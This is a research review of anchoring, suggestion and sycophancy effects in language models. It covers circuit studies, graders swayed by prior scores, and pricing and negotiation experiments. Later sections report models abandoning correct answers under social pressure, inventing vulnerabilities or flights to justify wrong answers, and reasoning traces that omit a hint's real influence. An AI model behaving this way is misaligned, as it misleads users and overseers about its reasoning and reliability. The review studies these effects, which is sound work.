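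The model's own reply of "Higher" or "Lower" had almost no effect on its estimate. This is evidence against autoregressive commitment as an explanation of comparison anchoring, because commitment would require the reply to influence the estimate. But the experiment could have missed such an influence, because it restored "Higher" while the anchor was still full of noise, so the context didn't show what the answer was supposed to be higher than. A better test would leave the anchor intact and replace "Higher" with "Lower".

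The recovery measure doesn't capture direction either. It can show that the anchor's activations helped determine the answer's first token, but not that they moved the estimate toward the anchor.

### Pathways between components

In a later paper, *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) use a measure that does have a direction. They turned 100 questions from the same database into multiple-choice questions with nine lettered numerical options, which always included the correct value and both anchors. The control prompt kept the slot-machine sentence but replaced the number with a string of X's of the same token length, so the sentence alone could not account for a difference. They tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

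Before a model computes probabilities, it gives each possible token a raw score called a logit. The researchers subtracted the logit of the anchor's letter from the logit of the correct letter:

m = logit(correct) − logit(anchor)

A lower m means that the anchor has become more probable relative to the correct answer. Δm is the change in m from the control prompt to the anchored prompt. Unlike the TVD, Δm does not shrink merely because an answer's probability is close to 100%, since a difference in logits is the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities. For high anchors, the average Δm was −0.31 in the base Llama and −2.29 in the base Qwen. The ratio of the correct answer's probability to the anchor's therefore fell by a factor of about 1.4 in Llama and about ten (e^2.29) in Qwen.

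The average answers moved toward both low and high anchors in all four models, but the multiple-choice format changed which anchors worked most reliably. The table gives the percentage of questions on which the weighted average moved toward the anchor, first in the earlier study, which scored the numbers directly, and then in the multiple-choice version.

| Model | Low anchor, numbers | High anchor, numbers | Low anchor, multiple choice | High anchor, multiple choice |
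|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 92% | 92% | 98% | 87% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 64% | 78% | 92% | 65% |
| Qwen2.5-7B (base) | 92% | 96% | 98% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 50% | 86% | 75% | 82% |

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct followed high anchors more often in the first format and low anchors more often in the second, so its weak response to low anchors in the earlier study is not a fixed property of the model. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct moved in the expected direction for both anchors on 66% of the questions when given nine options, but on only 2% when given two.

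The researchers then looked for the circuit behind the change in m. A circuit is a small part of the model that reproduces a behaviour. They treated the model as a network whose nodes are attention heads (the separate units within attention) and feed-forward networks. Its edges carry one node's output to another.

Patching every edge separately would take too many runs, so they used attribution patching. This method estimates each edge's effect by multiplying the difference in its activation between the control and anchored prompts by the sensitivity of m to that activation. A refined version, integrated gradients, averages the sensitivity over several points between the two prompts. The result is a ranking of edges by their estimated effect on m.

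To test a ranking, Owusu and colleagues ran the control prompt, kept the activations of the top-ranked edges and replaced all the others with activations from the anchored prompt. They then calculated faithfulness:

faithfulness = (m with the circuit kept − m with nothing kept) / (m with everything kept − m with nothing kept)

In a hypothetical example, m is 4 on the control prompt and 2 on the anchored prompt. If keeping 5% of the edges brings m to 3.8, those edges recover 1.8 of the difference of 2, or 90%. The researchers averaged faithfulness over circuits of different sizes to give each method a single score.

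With integrated gradients, the edge rankings scored between 0.92 and 0.97, while the rankings of whole nodes scored between 0.60 and 0.71. Random sets of edges scored between 0.25 and 0.33. Edges are a finer unit than nodes, and earlier work found the same advantage for edges on other tasks, so their higher scores here are only weak evidence that anchoring in particular depends on specific connections rather than on a few "biased" components.

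Low and high anchors shared much of their circuitry, including about two thirds of the top 5% of edges for each. An edge ranking made with either kind of anchor also worked well for the other on average across circuit sizes, but the match was less close for individual small circuits. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the top 5% of edges for low anchors recovered 46% of the high-anchor effect, while the top 5% for high anchors recovered 174% of the low-anchor effect.

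Circuits transferred less reliably between a base model and its instruction-tuned version. In the base Qwen with low anchors, the model's own top 5% of edges recovered 92% of the effect, but the top 5% from the instruction-tuned Qwen recovered only 29%. A method that removes anchoring by changing a few edges might therefore stop working after further training.

These shared pathways may be matching repeated text rather than adjusting an estimate. The anchor appears twice in the prompt, once in the slot-machine sentence and once among the options, so text matching would raise that option's score whether the number was high or low. The candidates for Gandhi's age also included both anchors, so the same explanation could apply to the earlier study. Leaving the anchor out of the options and checking whether nearby values still gain probability would distinguish text matching from a more general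 shift toward the anchor.

### Is anchoring shallow?

The circuit results agree with Huang and colleagues' claim for the model family they tested. In both versions of Llama, most of the effect came from edges starting in early layers, and it dropped sharply after the middle of the model. In both versions of Qwen, the effect came mainly from the middle and later layers. Anchoring therefore does not rely mainly on early layers in every model, even among models of similar size. Within each model, low and high anchors gave almost identical profiles.

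The evidence for Llama also does not show how long the anchor keeps influencing the computation. Causal tracing restores activations at the anchor's position, but attention can copy information from there to other positions. Suppose it copies the number to the final token in layer 10. Restoring the anchor's position in layer 5 would repair the copy, but restoring it in layer 20 would be too late. The map would show only an early effect, even though the copied number kept influencing the prediction through the last layer. Restoring activations at the final token would reveal this later influence, but the researchers did not include it among their selected tokens and reported the unselected tokens only as averages.

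The circuit study is ambiguous in a related way because it assigns each edge to the layer where it begins, so an edge from layer 5 to layer 25 counts as early. Both studies are consistent with Llama reading the anchor in early layers and using it in late ones.

Huang and colleagues also conclude from this shallowness that reasoning can weaken an anchor's influence. They used a language model to search DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces for mentions of the anchor, and found fewer mentions on questions where R1 was not anchored. But if R1 could answer a question without the anchor, it would both mention the anchor less and be less influenced by it, so the correlation does not show that the reasoning removed the anchor's effect.

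### Attributing an answer to parts of the prompt

Attribution methods measure how much each part of the prompt contributes to an answer, without examining the model's internal parts. Many use Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a joint payoff among players. Here, the players are parts of the prompt and the payoff is the log-probability of an answer. To calculate the anchor's share, a researcher compares the payoff with and without the anchor for every combination of the other parts, then takes a weighted average of the differences.

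*Anchors in the Machine* divides each prompt into four parts: a scene such as a spinning wheel, the comparison question, the request for an estimate, and the number. It measures each part's effect by comparing results with and without that part, for each of the eight combinations of the other three. It uses Banzhaf values, which give each of these eight differences a weight of 1/8. Shapley values would give 1/4 to the difference with none of the other parts present, 1/4 to the difference with all three, and 1/12 to each of the remaining six.

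The study's six models, which range from GPT-2 to Llama-2-7B, are small and old by 2026 standards. The study replaced an anchor of 10 with one of 65 and calculated each model's expected answer from its probabilities for all whole percentages from 0 to 100. The typical shift was 7.17 percentage points, an index of about 0.13. Tversky and Kahneman's subjects shifted by 20 points, but on a single question, so the comparison is approximate.

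The expected answer and the anchor's attribution often moved in opposite directions. For GPT-Neo-125M, the higher anchor raised the estimate in all ten tests, but the attribution fell in eight of them. Both rose strongly when Gemma-2B estimated the share of South American countries in the United Nations, with the estimate up 28.7 points.

Two features of the study's method make this disagreement less surprising. First, the study averages the attribution over all 101 possible answers, so a rise means that 65 made percentage answers in general more probable than 10 did, not that it favoured high percentages. Second, only one of the eight comparisons uses the complete prompt. When the other three parts are absent, the prompt is little more than "65." and "65?", and the probabilities that follow such a fragment are weak evidence of how the model answers a real question. The paper makes no claim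 about internal mechanisms.

### Numbers in images

An anchor can also reach a model through an image. Shalankin (2026), in *Don't Look at the Numbers*, asked six vision-language models, which take both images and text as input, to rate the visual appeal of 700 street scenes from 0 to 10. Each image had the text "Rate this image as X/10" over it, where X was 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10.

The share of variation in scores explained by the overlaid number ranged from 18% for Gemma-4-E4B to 77% for Qwen3-VL-8B. When asked for a score without step-by-step analysis, Qwen3-VL-8B returned exactly the overlaid number for every image marked 2, 4, 6 or 8. Asking models to analyse the image first did not remove the effect.

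Here the models are clearly copying, whereas an index of 1 on a numerical question can leave some doubt about whether a model is copying or estimating. But this may not be anchoring, because "Rate this image as 8/10" reads as an instruction, and a model that returns 8 may be obeying it. Shalankin therefore tried other wordings on three of the models. The bare text "X/10" had no significant effect on Gemma-4-E4B but shifted the other two models' ratings. "Score: X/10" had the largest effect, and "Another person rated this X/10" generally had the smallest.

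For five of the models, Shalankin also trained simple classifiers to read the overlaid number from the activations at each layer. By layer 12 at the latest, the classifiers identified the number at least 98% of the time. The activations that best predicted a model's rating of the unmarked image came from deeper layers, so the number may already be available when the model forms its judgement of the image. However, the classifiers show only that the number is present, and no patching experiment tested whether the model uses it. Shalankin also could not probe Qwen3-VL-8B, the model that copied the number, because only its outputs were available.

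### Attention and a planted falsehood

Shalankin suggests that Gemma-4-E4B's resistance may come partly from its architecture, because most of its attention covers only nearby tokens. The model was also trained differently from the others, so the comparison cannot isolate the cause. *From Architecture to Output* (Sadi, Tasin and Naeem, 2026) comes closer to isolating it by comparing two families of base models that share training data and a tokeniser. Pythia models use attention, which gives them access to every earlier token. Mamba models are state-space models, which carry forward a compressed summary of the text and update it with each token.

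The researchers wrote short texts about 111 facts, such as the capital of Australia, and planted a plausible false answer in each, such as Sydney. The texts had 9 or 31 lines, and the false statement came first, in the middle or last, which gave 666 tests per model. The table shows how often each model repeated the falsehood. The last column covers only the 31-line texts and the facts that both models got right without a text.

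| Approximate size (Pythia / Mamba) | Pythia, of 666 | Mamba, of 666 | Facts both models knew (Pythia / Mamba) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410M / 370M | 646 | 427 | 80 / 28 of 87 |
| 1B / 790M | 653 | 542 | 73 / 40 of 78 |
| 1.4B / 1.4B | 648 | 186 | 235 / 63 of 243 |
| 2.8B / 2.8B | 650 | 566 | 264 / 210 of 279 |

Pythia repeated the falsehood more often than Mamba in all four pairs. The researchers did not interpret a fifth pair of smaller models, because those models often failed to use the text at all. Mamba knew more of the facts, but this cannot explain the whole difference, because the difference remains for facts that both models knew. Mamba could also use the text when it did not know a fact. When the planted statement was true, the largest Mamba answered correctly for 7 of 8 such facts in the longer texts.

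Eight facts are a small sample. Sadi and colleagues note that Mamba may still read a statement less reliably when it conflicts with something the model has learned. The families also differ in ways other than attention. Mamba's results varied with size, from 186 repetitions at 1.4 billion parameters to 566 at 2.8 billion, so no single rate describes state-space models.

How strongly a model had learned a fact also mattered, mainly for Mamba. In the longer texts, the Mamba models repeated false statements about who wrote famous books 35% of the time, compared with 67% for false statements about capitals. The researchers suggest that a close association between a title and its author makes the false answer easier to resist. This fits the finding that models resist anchors when they are certain, but this test measured whether the model repeated a false answer, so the compression of probabilities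 near 100% is not a problem in the same way.

Knowing the fact did little to protect Pythia, whereas gpt-oss-120B's estimates of real quantities did not move at all in Bose's test. The prompts may account for much of this contrast. Sadi and colleagues began each one with two worked examples that told the model to answer only from the text, so a model that repeated "Sydney" was following the instruction and Mamba was ignoring it when it answered correctly. The experiment shows that architecture can affect how strongly a model relies on its context, but it differs from an anchoring test that uses a slot-machine number, because nothing in such a test instructs the model to use the number.

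## What happens when the prompt contains someone else's score or suggested answer?

A model that moves toward a suggested answer could be using it as evidence, deferring to the person who made it, or anchoring on it. The final answer can look the same in each case. Probability theory helps distinguish these cases by specifying how far a suggestion should move an estimate if the model treats it purely as evidence.

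### When is it reasonable to follow a suggestion?

Suppose a model's own estimate of some quantity is 100, with a standard deviation of 20. A colleague suggests 140, and the colleague's estimates have a standard deviation of 40. If the two errors are independent and normally distributed, Bayes' rule gives an average in which each estimate counts in proportion to 1 divided by its variance:

combined estimate = (100/20² + 140/40²) / (1/20² + 1/40²) = 108

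The model's own estimate gets a weight of 0.8 and the colleague's suggestion gets 0.2, so the model should move 8 of the 40 units toward the suggestion, from 100 to 108. If the colleague had suggested 60 instead of 140, the answer would be 92. The anchoring index for this pair of suggestions is (108 − 92) / (140 − 60) = 0.2, even though the model's adjustment is rational. The index would be 0.5 if the colleague were as reliable as the model, and it should be 0 if the number came from a slot machine.

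The simple formula moves the estimate a fifth of the way to the suggestion, however absurd the suggestion is, so a suggestion of 1,000 would produce an answer of 280. A sensible estimator would also allow for the possibility that the colleague is guessing. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the colleague's number is a pure guess, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1,000. The reasonable shift then grows with distance at first but later nearly disappears. The estimate should rise by about 7 for a suggestion of 140, about 8 for 200, and almost nothing for 300, because a competent colleague would hardly ever suggest 300.

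A model that ignored every suggestion would discard information, which is the concern behind *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026). This is difficult to study because experimenters rarely know how much reliability a model assigns to a source.

### Earlier scores in automated grading

Companies use language models to grade text that other models have written, and an earlier grade may still be in the prompt when the model grades a revision. Kapetanovic and colleagues tested the effect of random prior scores with three versions of a grading prompt. The plain version contained the task, the answer and the grading criteria. A second version added that the answer was a revision, and the anchored version also gave the attempt number and a prior score.

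The researchers used 20 fixed texts, which GPT-5.2 had written to be "competent but not exceptional". Eight models each graded every text 100 times in each version at each of four temperatures. Of the 192,000 attempted evaluations, 185,271 produced a usable score. The table compares the anchored version with the plain one. A text passes if it scores at least 4 out of 5.

| Model | Change in mean score | 95% interval | Change in pass rate (percentage points) |
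|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.706 | −1.139 to −0.245 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 | −0.457 to −0.361 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 | −0.326 to −0.221 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.254 | −0.298 to −0.208 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.233 | −0.324 to −0.150 | −8.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.072 | −0.130 to −0.001 | −5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.025 | −0.050 to −0.001 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.009 | −0.054 to 0.038 | +4.2 |

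Claude Sonnet 4.5 lowered its scores the most, but its interval is also the widest, so its result depends heavily on which texts it graded. The effect averaged −0.05 for code reviews and about −0.3 for summaries, creative writing and factual answers.

Kapetanovic and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 one creative-writing text with prior scores of 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 and 3.9, and found that the value of the prior score made almost no difference. The model's mean score was 5.00 with the plain prompt, 4.80 when the prompt mentioned a revision, and 4.36 when it included a prior score. The probability that the score began with a 4 rose from 7% to 100%. Anchoring would normally make a prior score of 1 lower the model's score more than a prior score of 3.9 would. The researchers describe the pattern they found as a threshold-like response, in which the presence of the metadata matters more than the number.

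The evidence for a threshold is thin. The mean of 4.36 shows that GPT-4.1 was using decimals, and the probability of the first digit can't capture a change from 4.2 to 4.6. On a different text, a summary, each additional point in the prior score raised GPT-4.1's own score by 0.27, which amounts to almost 0.8 points between prior scores of 1.0 and 3.9.

It is also unclear how much of the overall effect is anchoring. The anchored prompt adds an attempt number as well as a score, and every prior score was below the pass mark. A model might mark down any text that has already failed, whatever its score. Testing prior scores of 5 would help settle this, since anchoring should then raise low grades. A control prompt with the same layout and an irrelevant number, which the researchers call for, would also help.

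A second experiment used 441 messages from a commercial system that checks messaging campaigns against content rules. People had assigned each message one of three labels, and GPT-4.1 had to choose a label too. An older classifier had mislabelled 222 of the messages. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.62% of these errors when it saw only the message, 22.97% when the prompt mentioned a revision, and 11.26% when the prompt also contained the classifier's wrong label. The prompt with the wrong label therefore produced 48% fewer corrections than the message alone. Mentioning a revision cannot explain this drop, because it had hardly any effect on its own.

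The classifier had labelled the other 219 messages correctly, and for these the researchers put a randomly chosen wrong label in the prompt. GPT-4.1 had judged 167 of them correctly without the wrong label. It switched to the wrong label on 17 of those 167 (10.18%) when the prompt included it.

These errors are harmful in practice, but they need not be irrational. The old classifier was right about half the time overall, so its labels may well have carried some information. The researchers selected the 222 messages because the classifier had mislabeled them, so any reliance on its labels was bound to reduce accuracy, but GPT-4.1 had no information about that selection.

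### Suggested prices

Cohen and Hage-Youssef, in *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations*, varied both the suggestion and its source. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini to price a premium T-shirt and collected more than 350,000 recommendations. The product brief gave a unit cost of $12 and a range of $40 to $95 for comparable shirts. Without a suggestion, the median recommendation was $65 from Claude and $58 from GPT.

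The researchers then added a sentence such as "An intern on the team suggested $78 to be the right price," using eight prices and seven sources. In one design, the suggestion came before the model answered. In the other, the model first recommended a price, and the user then asked whether it was sure and stated the suggestion. The table shows the average shift in the first design and, for the second, how often the model adopted the exact suggested price after one challenge.

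| Suggested price (Claude / GPT) | Shift, Claude | Shift, GPT | Adopted after challenge, Claude | Adopted after challenge, GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 / $10 | −$0.91 | −$5.26 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| $30 / $26 | −$4.35 | −$8.30 | 83.5% | 0.0% |
| $52 / $47 | −$5.38 | −$4.51 | 99.6% | 25.9% |
| $65 / $58 | +$0.49 | +$3.55 | 99.8% | 65.6% |
| $78 / $70 | +$6.41 | +$11.42 | 97.5% | 32.1% |
| $100 / $90 | +$5.40 | +$17.76 | 63.6% | 0.8% |
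| $160 / $160 | +$5.20 | +$12.74 | 12.6% | 0.0% |
| $1,000 / $1,000 | +$0.48 | +$5.55 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

When the suggestion came first, both models gave implausible prices less weight. The anchoring index (calculated from means) is 0.45 for Claude and 0.69 for GPT with suggestions 20% above and below the median, but only 0.04 for Claude and 0.12 for GPT with suggestions of $10 and $160. This resembles the Bayesian estimator that doubts its colleague, and a mechanical pull toward any number in the prompt would not easily explain it.

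GPT's average price without a suggestion was $56.97. A suggestion of $58 raised it to about $60.50, and the same suggestion from an intern raised it to about $63. A pull toward $58 cannot raise the average above $58, so the added sentence must have affected GPT's prices in some other way. That effect may also explain part of the increase after the absurd suggestion of $1,000.

Claude gave more weight to more credible sources. A suggested price of $52 lowered Claude's own price by $2.66 when it came from an intern and by $7.92 when it came from the consulting firm McKinsey. At $78, "a previous analysis" with no named author had about as much influence as McKinsey ($8.53 and $8.46). This suggests Claude was using the suggestions as evidence more than deferring to their sources, since an anonymous analysis has no person to defer to. GPT was less consistent. A suggestion of $70 moved its price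 by roughly $11 whatever the source. When the suggestion was $58, GPT's own median, it repeated that price 82.3% of the time if it came from the user's manager but only 44.7% of the time if it came from McKinsey, which looks more like deference to rank.

Another result fits the Bayesian account less well. Cohen and Hage-Youssef repeated the first design with briefs that were vaguer or left out the target margin and the cost of acquiring customers. A model with less information should rely more on a suggestion, but the effects stayed about the same. The shortened briefs may still have contained enough information, because they listed the price ranges of competing shirts.

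The challenge had a much larger effect on Claude than the same suggestion had at the start. When the suggested price was $78, Claude recommended exactly that price 14.8% of the time if the suggestion came first and 97.5% of the time after one challenge. In one exchange, Claude had recommended $48 as a competitive launch price. When told that an intern had suggested $160, it changed its recommendation to $160 and reclassified the shirt as a luxury product. At the higher suggested prices, Claude's answers split into two groups, one at the suggested price and one near its original recommendation, whereas weighing the two estimates would usually produce a price between them.

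The two designs differ in timing, and "Are you sure?" also implies that the user doubts the answer. Still, Claude usually abandoned its own price even though that price was already in the context, which counts against any simple version of autoregressive commitment. GPT kept its first price more often. Even after five challenges, it had adopted the suggested $90 in only 10.7% of conversations, while Claude had adopted the suggested $100 in 99.3%.

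Neither model was the strongest available from its developer. Cohen and Hage-Youssef also tried Gemini 3 Flash and found that suggested prices and sources had little effect on it, but they left it out of the main analysis because they considered its answers unreliable. The effects they report may therefore be less general than results from two companies' models would suggest.

### Opening offers

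In a negotiation, a price is also a bargaining move. Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, had one model bargain with another over 161 items from an online bargaining dataset. In the anchoring condition, they told the seller to open above its target price. For one apartment, the seller's target was $2,550 and the buyer's was $1,530. When GPT-4o played both sides without this instruction, the seller opened at $2,550 and settled for $2,150. With the instruction, it opened at $2,750 and settled for $2,450.

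The researchers scored each deal for the buyer:

buyer's utility = (highest acceptable price − agreed price) / (highest acceptable price − target price)

The researchers derived the buyer's highest acceptable price from the two targets, which gives $2,244 for the apartment. The buyer's utility was therefore about 0.13 in the normal negotiation and −0.29 after the high opening offer. Utility can fall below zero because the researchers never told the buyer this price. Across all items, high opening offers reduced the buyer's utility by 0.38 for GPT-4o.

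Takenami and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that reasoning models are less prone to anchoring. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 lost 0.40, no better than GPT-4o. It did better than GPT-4o only when the prompt revealed the seller's tactic, losing 0.20 compared with 0.32. The reasoning model QwQ did better even without that information, losing 0.26 compared with 0.41 for Qwen2.5, the model it was built on.

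A higher final price is weak evidence that the buyer's judgement has shifted. The buyer can infer something from an opening offer about what the seller will accept, and a seller instructed to start high may also concede less later. A more direct test would be to stop the negotiation after the first offer and ask the buyer what the item is worth.

### Error counts and earlier verdicts

In *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, Dekun Yang also directly compared a false error count that was two too high with one that was two too low. This difference of four shifted the counts reported by GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 3.3 to 3.7 errors, or 82–94% of the difference. It shifted the two Gemini models' counts by about 0.2 or less.

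GPT-5.4's count shifted by 82% of the difference between the two stated counts, so it did not overshoot the number in the prompt. Its index on Yang's scale is 1.928, but that index divides the change in its count by the true number of errors, not by the change in the prompt. The index is high because GPT-5.4 reported about seven errors too many when the prompt gave no number, so a low stated count reduced its total by a large amount.

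The models mostly matched the stated number rather than finding the right errors. In one passage with four errors, GPT-4o found only one of them when the prompt gave no count. When the prompt said there were six, it listed the same error and five unsupported ones. Stating the true count improved the models' agreement with that count by 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, but improved the accuracy of their corrections by only 0.04. Yang notes that the design cannot separate anchoring from imitation or from following instructions.

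Some models move away from a suggestion. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) told eight models that an automated analysis had marked a piece of code SAFE or VULNERABLE, then asked whether the code was safe or vulnerable to attack. Their main dataset pairs 435 vulnerable pieces of C and C++ code with 435 harmless counterparts. GPT 5.2 and Mistral Small 3 each detected about 9 percentage points fewer of the vulnerable pieces after VULNERABLE than after SAFE. Llama 3.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 moved toward the suggestion, detecting 41 and 28 points more.

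For GPT 5.2, the reversal came almost entirely from the VULNERABLE label, which reduced detection by 9 points compared with a neutral prompt. The researchers suggest that the explicit verdict made the model suspicious. Moving away from the verdict would make sense only if such verdicts were usually wrong, and the prompt gave no reason to think they were. Mistral's response also depended on wording. When the prompt said the code had passed or failed its pre-merge checks, Mistral followed the verdict, with a 22-point difference in the expected direction. A fixed tendency to copy or approach an anchor would not reverse direction when the wording changed.

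Shahriar and colleagues argue that the models were biased rather than using the context sensibly, because false alarms rose almost exactly as much as correct detections. They reason that inspecting harmless code more closely should not turn up more vulnerabilities. But the models could barely tell vulnerable code from harmless code, and about half of what they flagged was harmless whatever the prompt said. An inspector with so little evidence would be right to rely on an earlier verdict, and would then flag more code of both kinds.

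The stronger evidence is that models invented reasons, because background information can justify greater suspicion but not the description of a flaw that doesn't exist. In a related condition, the prompt attributed the code to a distinguished security engineer. GPT 5.2 then flagged nine vulnerable pieces that it had otherwise called safe, but it identified the real flaw in only two of them.

### Sycophancy

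The pricing challenge closely follows an older test of sycophancy that contains no suggested answer. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues let models answer a question and then asked, "Are you sure?" GPT-4 changed its answer 32% of the time, and Claude 1.3 changed its answer 86% of the time. Claude 1.3's accuracy fell by 27% on average across six datasets, the largest drop among the models. Switches from correct to incorrect answers were more common than the reverse.

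Anchoring cannot explain this, because the user gives the model no number or answer to move toward. The question might be weak evidence of a mistake, since people are more likely to ask it when an answer looks wrong, but that would hardly justify giving up 86% of answers. The result held even when the models were at least 95% confident in their answers. In Owusu and Feldman's experiments, however, certainty was associated with resistance to the slot-machine number. The two studies used different models and measures, but the contrast suggests that social pressure and incidental numbers may affect models differently.

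Comparing the effects of correct and incorrect suggestions shows whether a model evaluates them. *Check My Work?* (2025) did this with simulated students who mentioned an answer when asking for help. For GPT-4.1-nano, the smallest model tested, a correct suggestion raised accuracy by up to 14.7 percentage points and an incorrect one lowered it by up to 15. Because the model was right 68% of the time without a suggestion, its accuracy could rise by at most 32 points but fall by as many as 68. Relative to those limits, correct suggestions were about twice as effective. GPT-4.1-nano may therefore have had some ability to tell correct suggestions from incorrect ones, although it still followed many incorrect ones. Both kinds of suggestion affected the full-sized models less.

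### Do models acknowledge the hint?

In early studies, reasoning traces were an unreliable guide to why a model followed a suggestion. Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that suggested answers and other cues in a prompt could sway a model without appearing in its step-by-step explanation, as Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me*. Chen and colleagues (2025) then found that when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

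Young extended the test to 12 open-weight reasoning models and 498 multiple-choice questions. Each hint suggested a wrong answer. One hint attributed it to a Stanford professor, another to the model itself in an earlier conversation, and others to an answer key. Young counted a hint as influential if the model switched from its original answer to the suggested one. This happened in 2,034 of 5,976 runs (about a third) with the professor hint, and in 650 (about 11%) with the hint about the model's own earlier choice.

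Models acknowledged the professor 97.3% of the time according to a procedure that first searched the traces for phrases such as "the professor said", but only 53.9% of the time according to Claude Sonnet 4, which Young asked to judge whether the reasoning actually depended on the hint. Models therefore mentioned the professor almost every time, but often presented their answer as independent reasoning. By Claude's judgement, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged text hints of all kinds 74.8% of the time, well above the earlier 39%. Young's hints were more explicit, which may account for some of the gap.

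Users often see only the final answers, which were less informative than the traces. A simple keyword count found mentions of the hint in 93% of gpt-oss-120B's traces and in none of its final answers.

Even when a model mentions the hint in its reasoning, that does not establish how the hint affected its answer. A model that writes "the professor is probably right" could be weighing evidence or deferring to status. If the reasoning trace omits the hint, the model may have anchored on it or used it as evidence without saying so.

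### Controls that separate the explanations

Outputs and reasoning traces are both ambiguous, so the experiment has to be designed to tell the explanations apart. The table shows what each explanation predicts if it is the only one that applies.

| Change to the prompt | Use of evidence | Deference to a person | Anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| State that the number is random | No shift | No shift | Shift remains |
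| Give the same source a better track record | Larger shift | Little change | Little change |
| Give the source higher status but the same track record | Little change | Larger shift | Little change |
| Question the answer without suggesting another | Small shift at most | Frequent changes of answer | No effect |

Jhang's comparison of a random-number generator with a reliable reference source does not test for deference, since neither source is a person. Job titles, as in the pricing experiment, indicate both status and expertise, so a model may treat McKinsey as both more important and more accurate than an intern. An experimenter could separate the two by stating each source's past accuracy in the prompt, for example that the intern's last 50 prices were closer to the eventual market price than the manager's. A model that uses suggestions as evidence should then follow the intern.

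## Do models defend early wrong answers that they can recognise as false?

GPT-4 gave its false factorisation of 9677 in an experiment where nobody suggested an answer to it. Zhang and colleagues asked whether language models state falsehoods only when they lack the relevant knowledge. They suspected that a model sometimes makes a false claim to support a wrong answer it has just given, even though it would reject that claim in a separate conversation. They tested ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and GPT-4 in April and May 2023, and added Meta's open model Llama-2-70B-chat for the version they published in 2024. Newer models have replaced all three.

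### The questions and the two-stage test

The experiment used three sets of 500 yes/no questions. The primality questions asked whether each of 500 random primes between 1,000 and 20,000 was prime. The senator questions asked whether any US senator had both represented a given state and attended a given college, and the researchers removed every pair for which such a senator existed. Each flight question listed 12 one-way flights among 14 cities and asked whether a series of flights led from one specified city to another, but no such series ever existed.

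The correct answer is always yes for the questions about primes and always no for those about senators and flights. The researchers fixed the answers this way so that justifying a mistake would require a specific claim that is easy to check. A model that calls a prime composite will usually offer factors, and a model that wrongly answers yes to the other questions will name a senator or a route.

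The researchers first recorded whether the model's answer was right. For each wrong answer, they then took the false claim from the explanation and asked the same model about it in a new session, without the wrong answer in its context. If the model rejected the claim, they counted it as a snowballed hallucination.

In one test, researchers gave GPT-4 a list of flights and asked whether a series of them went from city F to city I. The only flight into I left from B, the only flight into B left from G, and no flight went to G, so there was no route from F to I. GPT-4 answered "Yes" and listed flights from F to H, H to K, K to G, G to B and B to I. All but K to G were on the list. In a new session, the researchers gave GPT-4 the list again and asked whether K to G was a valid flight. It replied that there was no such direct flight.

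All 500 flight questions have the same underlying map, in which the cities form two groups with no flights between them. The start and destination are always in different groups, so any route must include an invented connection. GPT-4 invented one at K, a city with no outgoing flights.

### What the models got wrong and what they rejected

GPT-4 began its response with "Yes" or "No" 95.67% of the time, and ChatGPT did so 98.40% of the time. Averaged over the three sets of questions, GPT-4 answered 16.6% correctly and ChatGPT 39.87%. When the researchers asked the models separately about the false claims they had made to support their answers, GPT-4 rejected 87.03% of its claims and ChatGPT 67.37%. Zhang and colleagues later reported that Llama-2 rejected 94%.

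The table gives the results for each set, including a rerun from March 2024, by which time OpenAI had updated its models.

| Model | Wrong answers: flights | Wrong answers: primes | Wrong answers: senators | False claims rejected: flights | False claims rejected: primes | False claims rejected: senators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (2023) | 82.0% | 67.8% | 30.6% | 96.6% | 36.9% | 64.1% |
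| GPT-4 (2023) | 88.4% | 74.8% | 87.0% | 94.3% | 92.5% | 74.3% |
| Llama-2-70B-chat | 97.4% | 49.6% | 53.0% | 97.3% | 86.7% | 97.0% |
| GPT-3.5 (March 2024) | 97.0% | 94.6% | 74.2% | 95.7% | 99.4% | 77.1% |
| GPT-4 (March 2024) | 76.2% | 98.8% | 52.6% | 93.4% | 96.8% | 90.1% |

Two of the figures for senators are uncertain. The paper gives ChatGPT's 2023 rejection rate as 68.6%, but its counts, 98 of 153, come to the 64.1% in the table. This correction lowers ChatGPT's average from 67.37% to about 65.9%. For the 2024 rerun of GPT-3.5, the paper reports 371 wrong answers in one place and 471 in another, so the rejection rate could be 97.8% instead of 77.1%.

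The averages also don't show how much the results differed between the sets. In 2023, ChatGPT rejected nearly all of its invented flights but accepted 63% of its false factors. Most of its false factorisations therefore don't count as snowballing by the researchers' definition, and may reflect poor arithmetic.

### An answer before the explanation

Zhang and colleagues expected snowballing on questions that meet two conditions. First, the model states its answer before explaining it, as people often do with yes/no questions, so a coherent explanation has to agree with that answer. Second, the problem takes more sequential steps than the model can perform before it writes its first word, so the answer is partly a guess.

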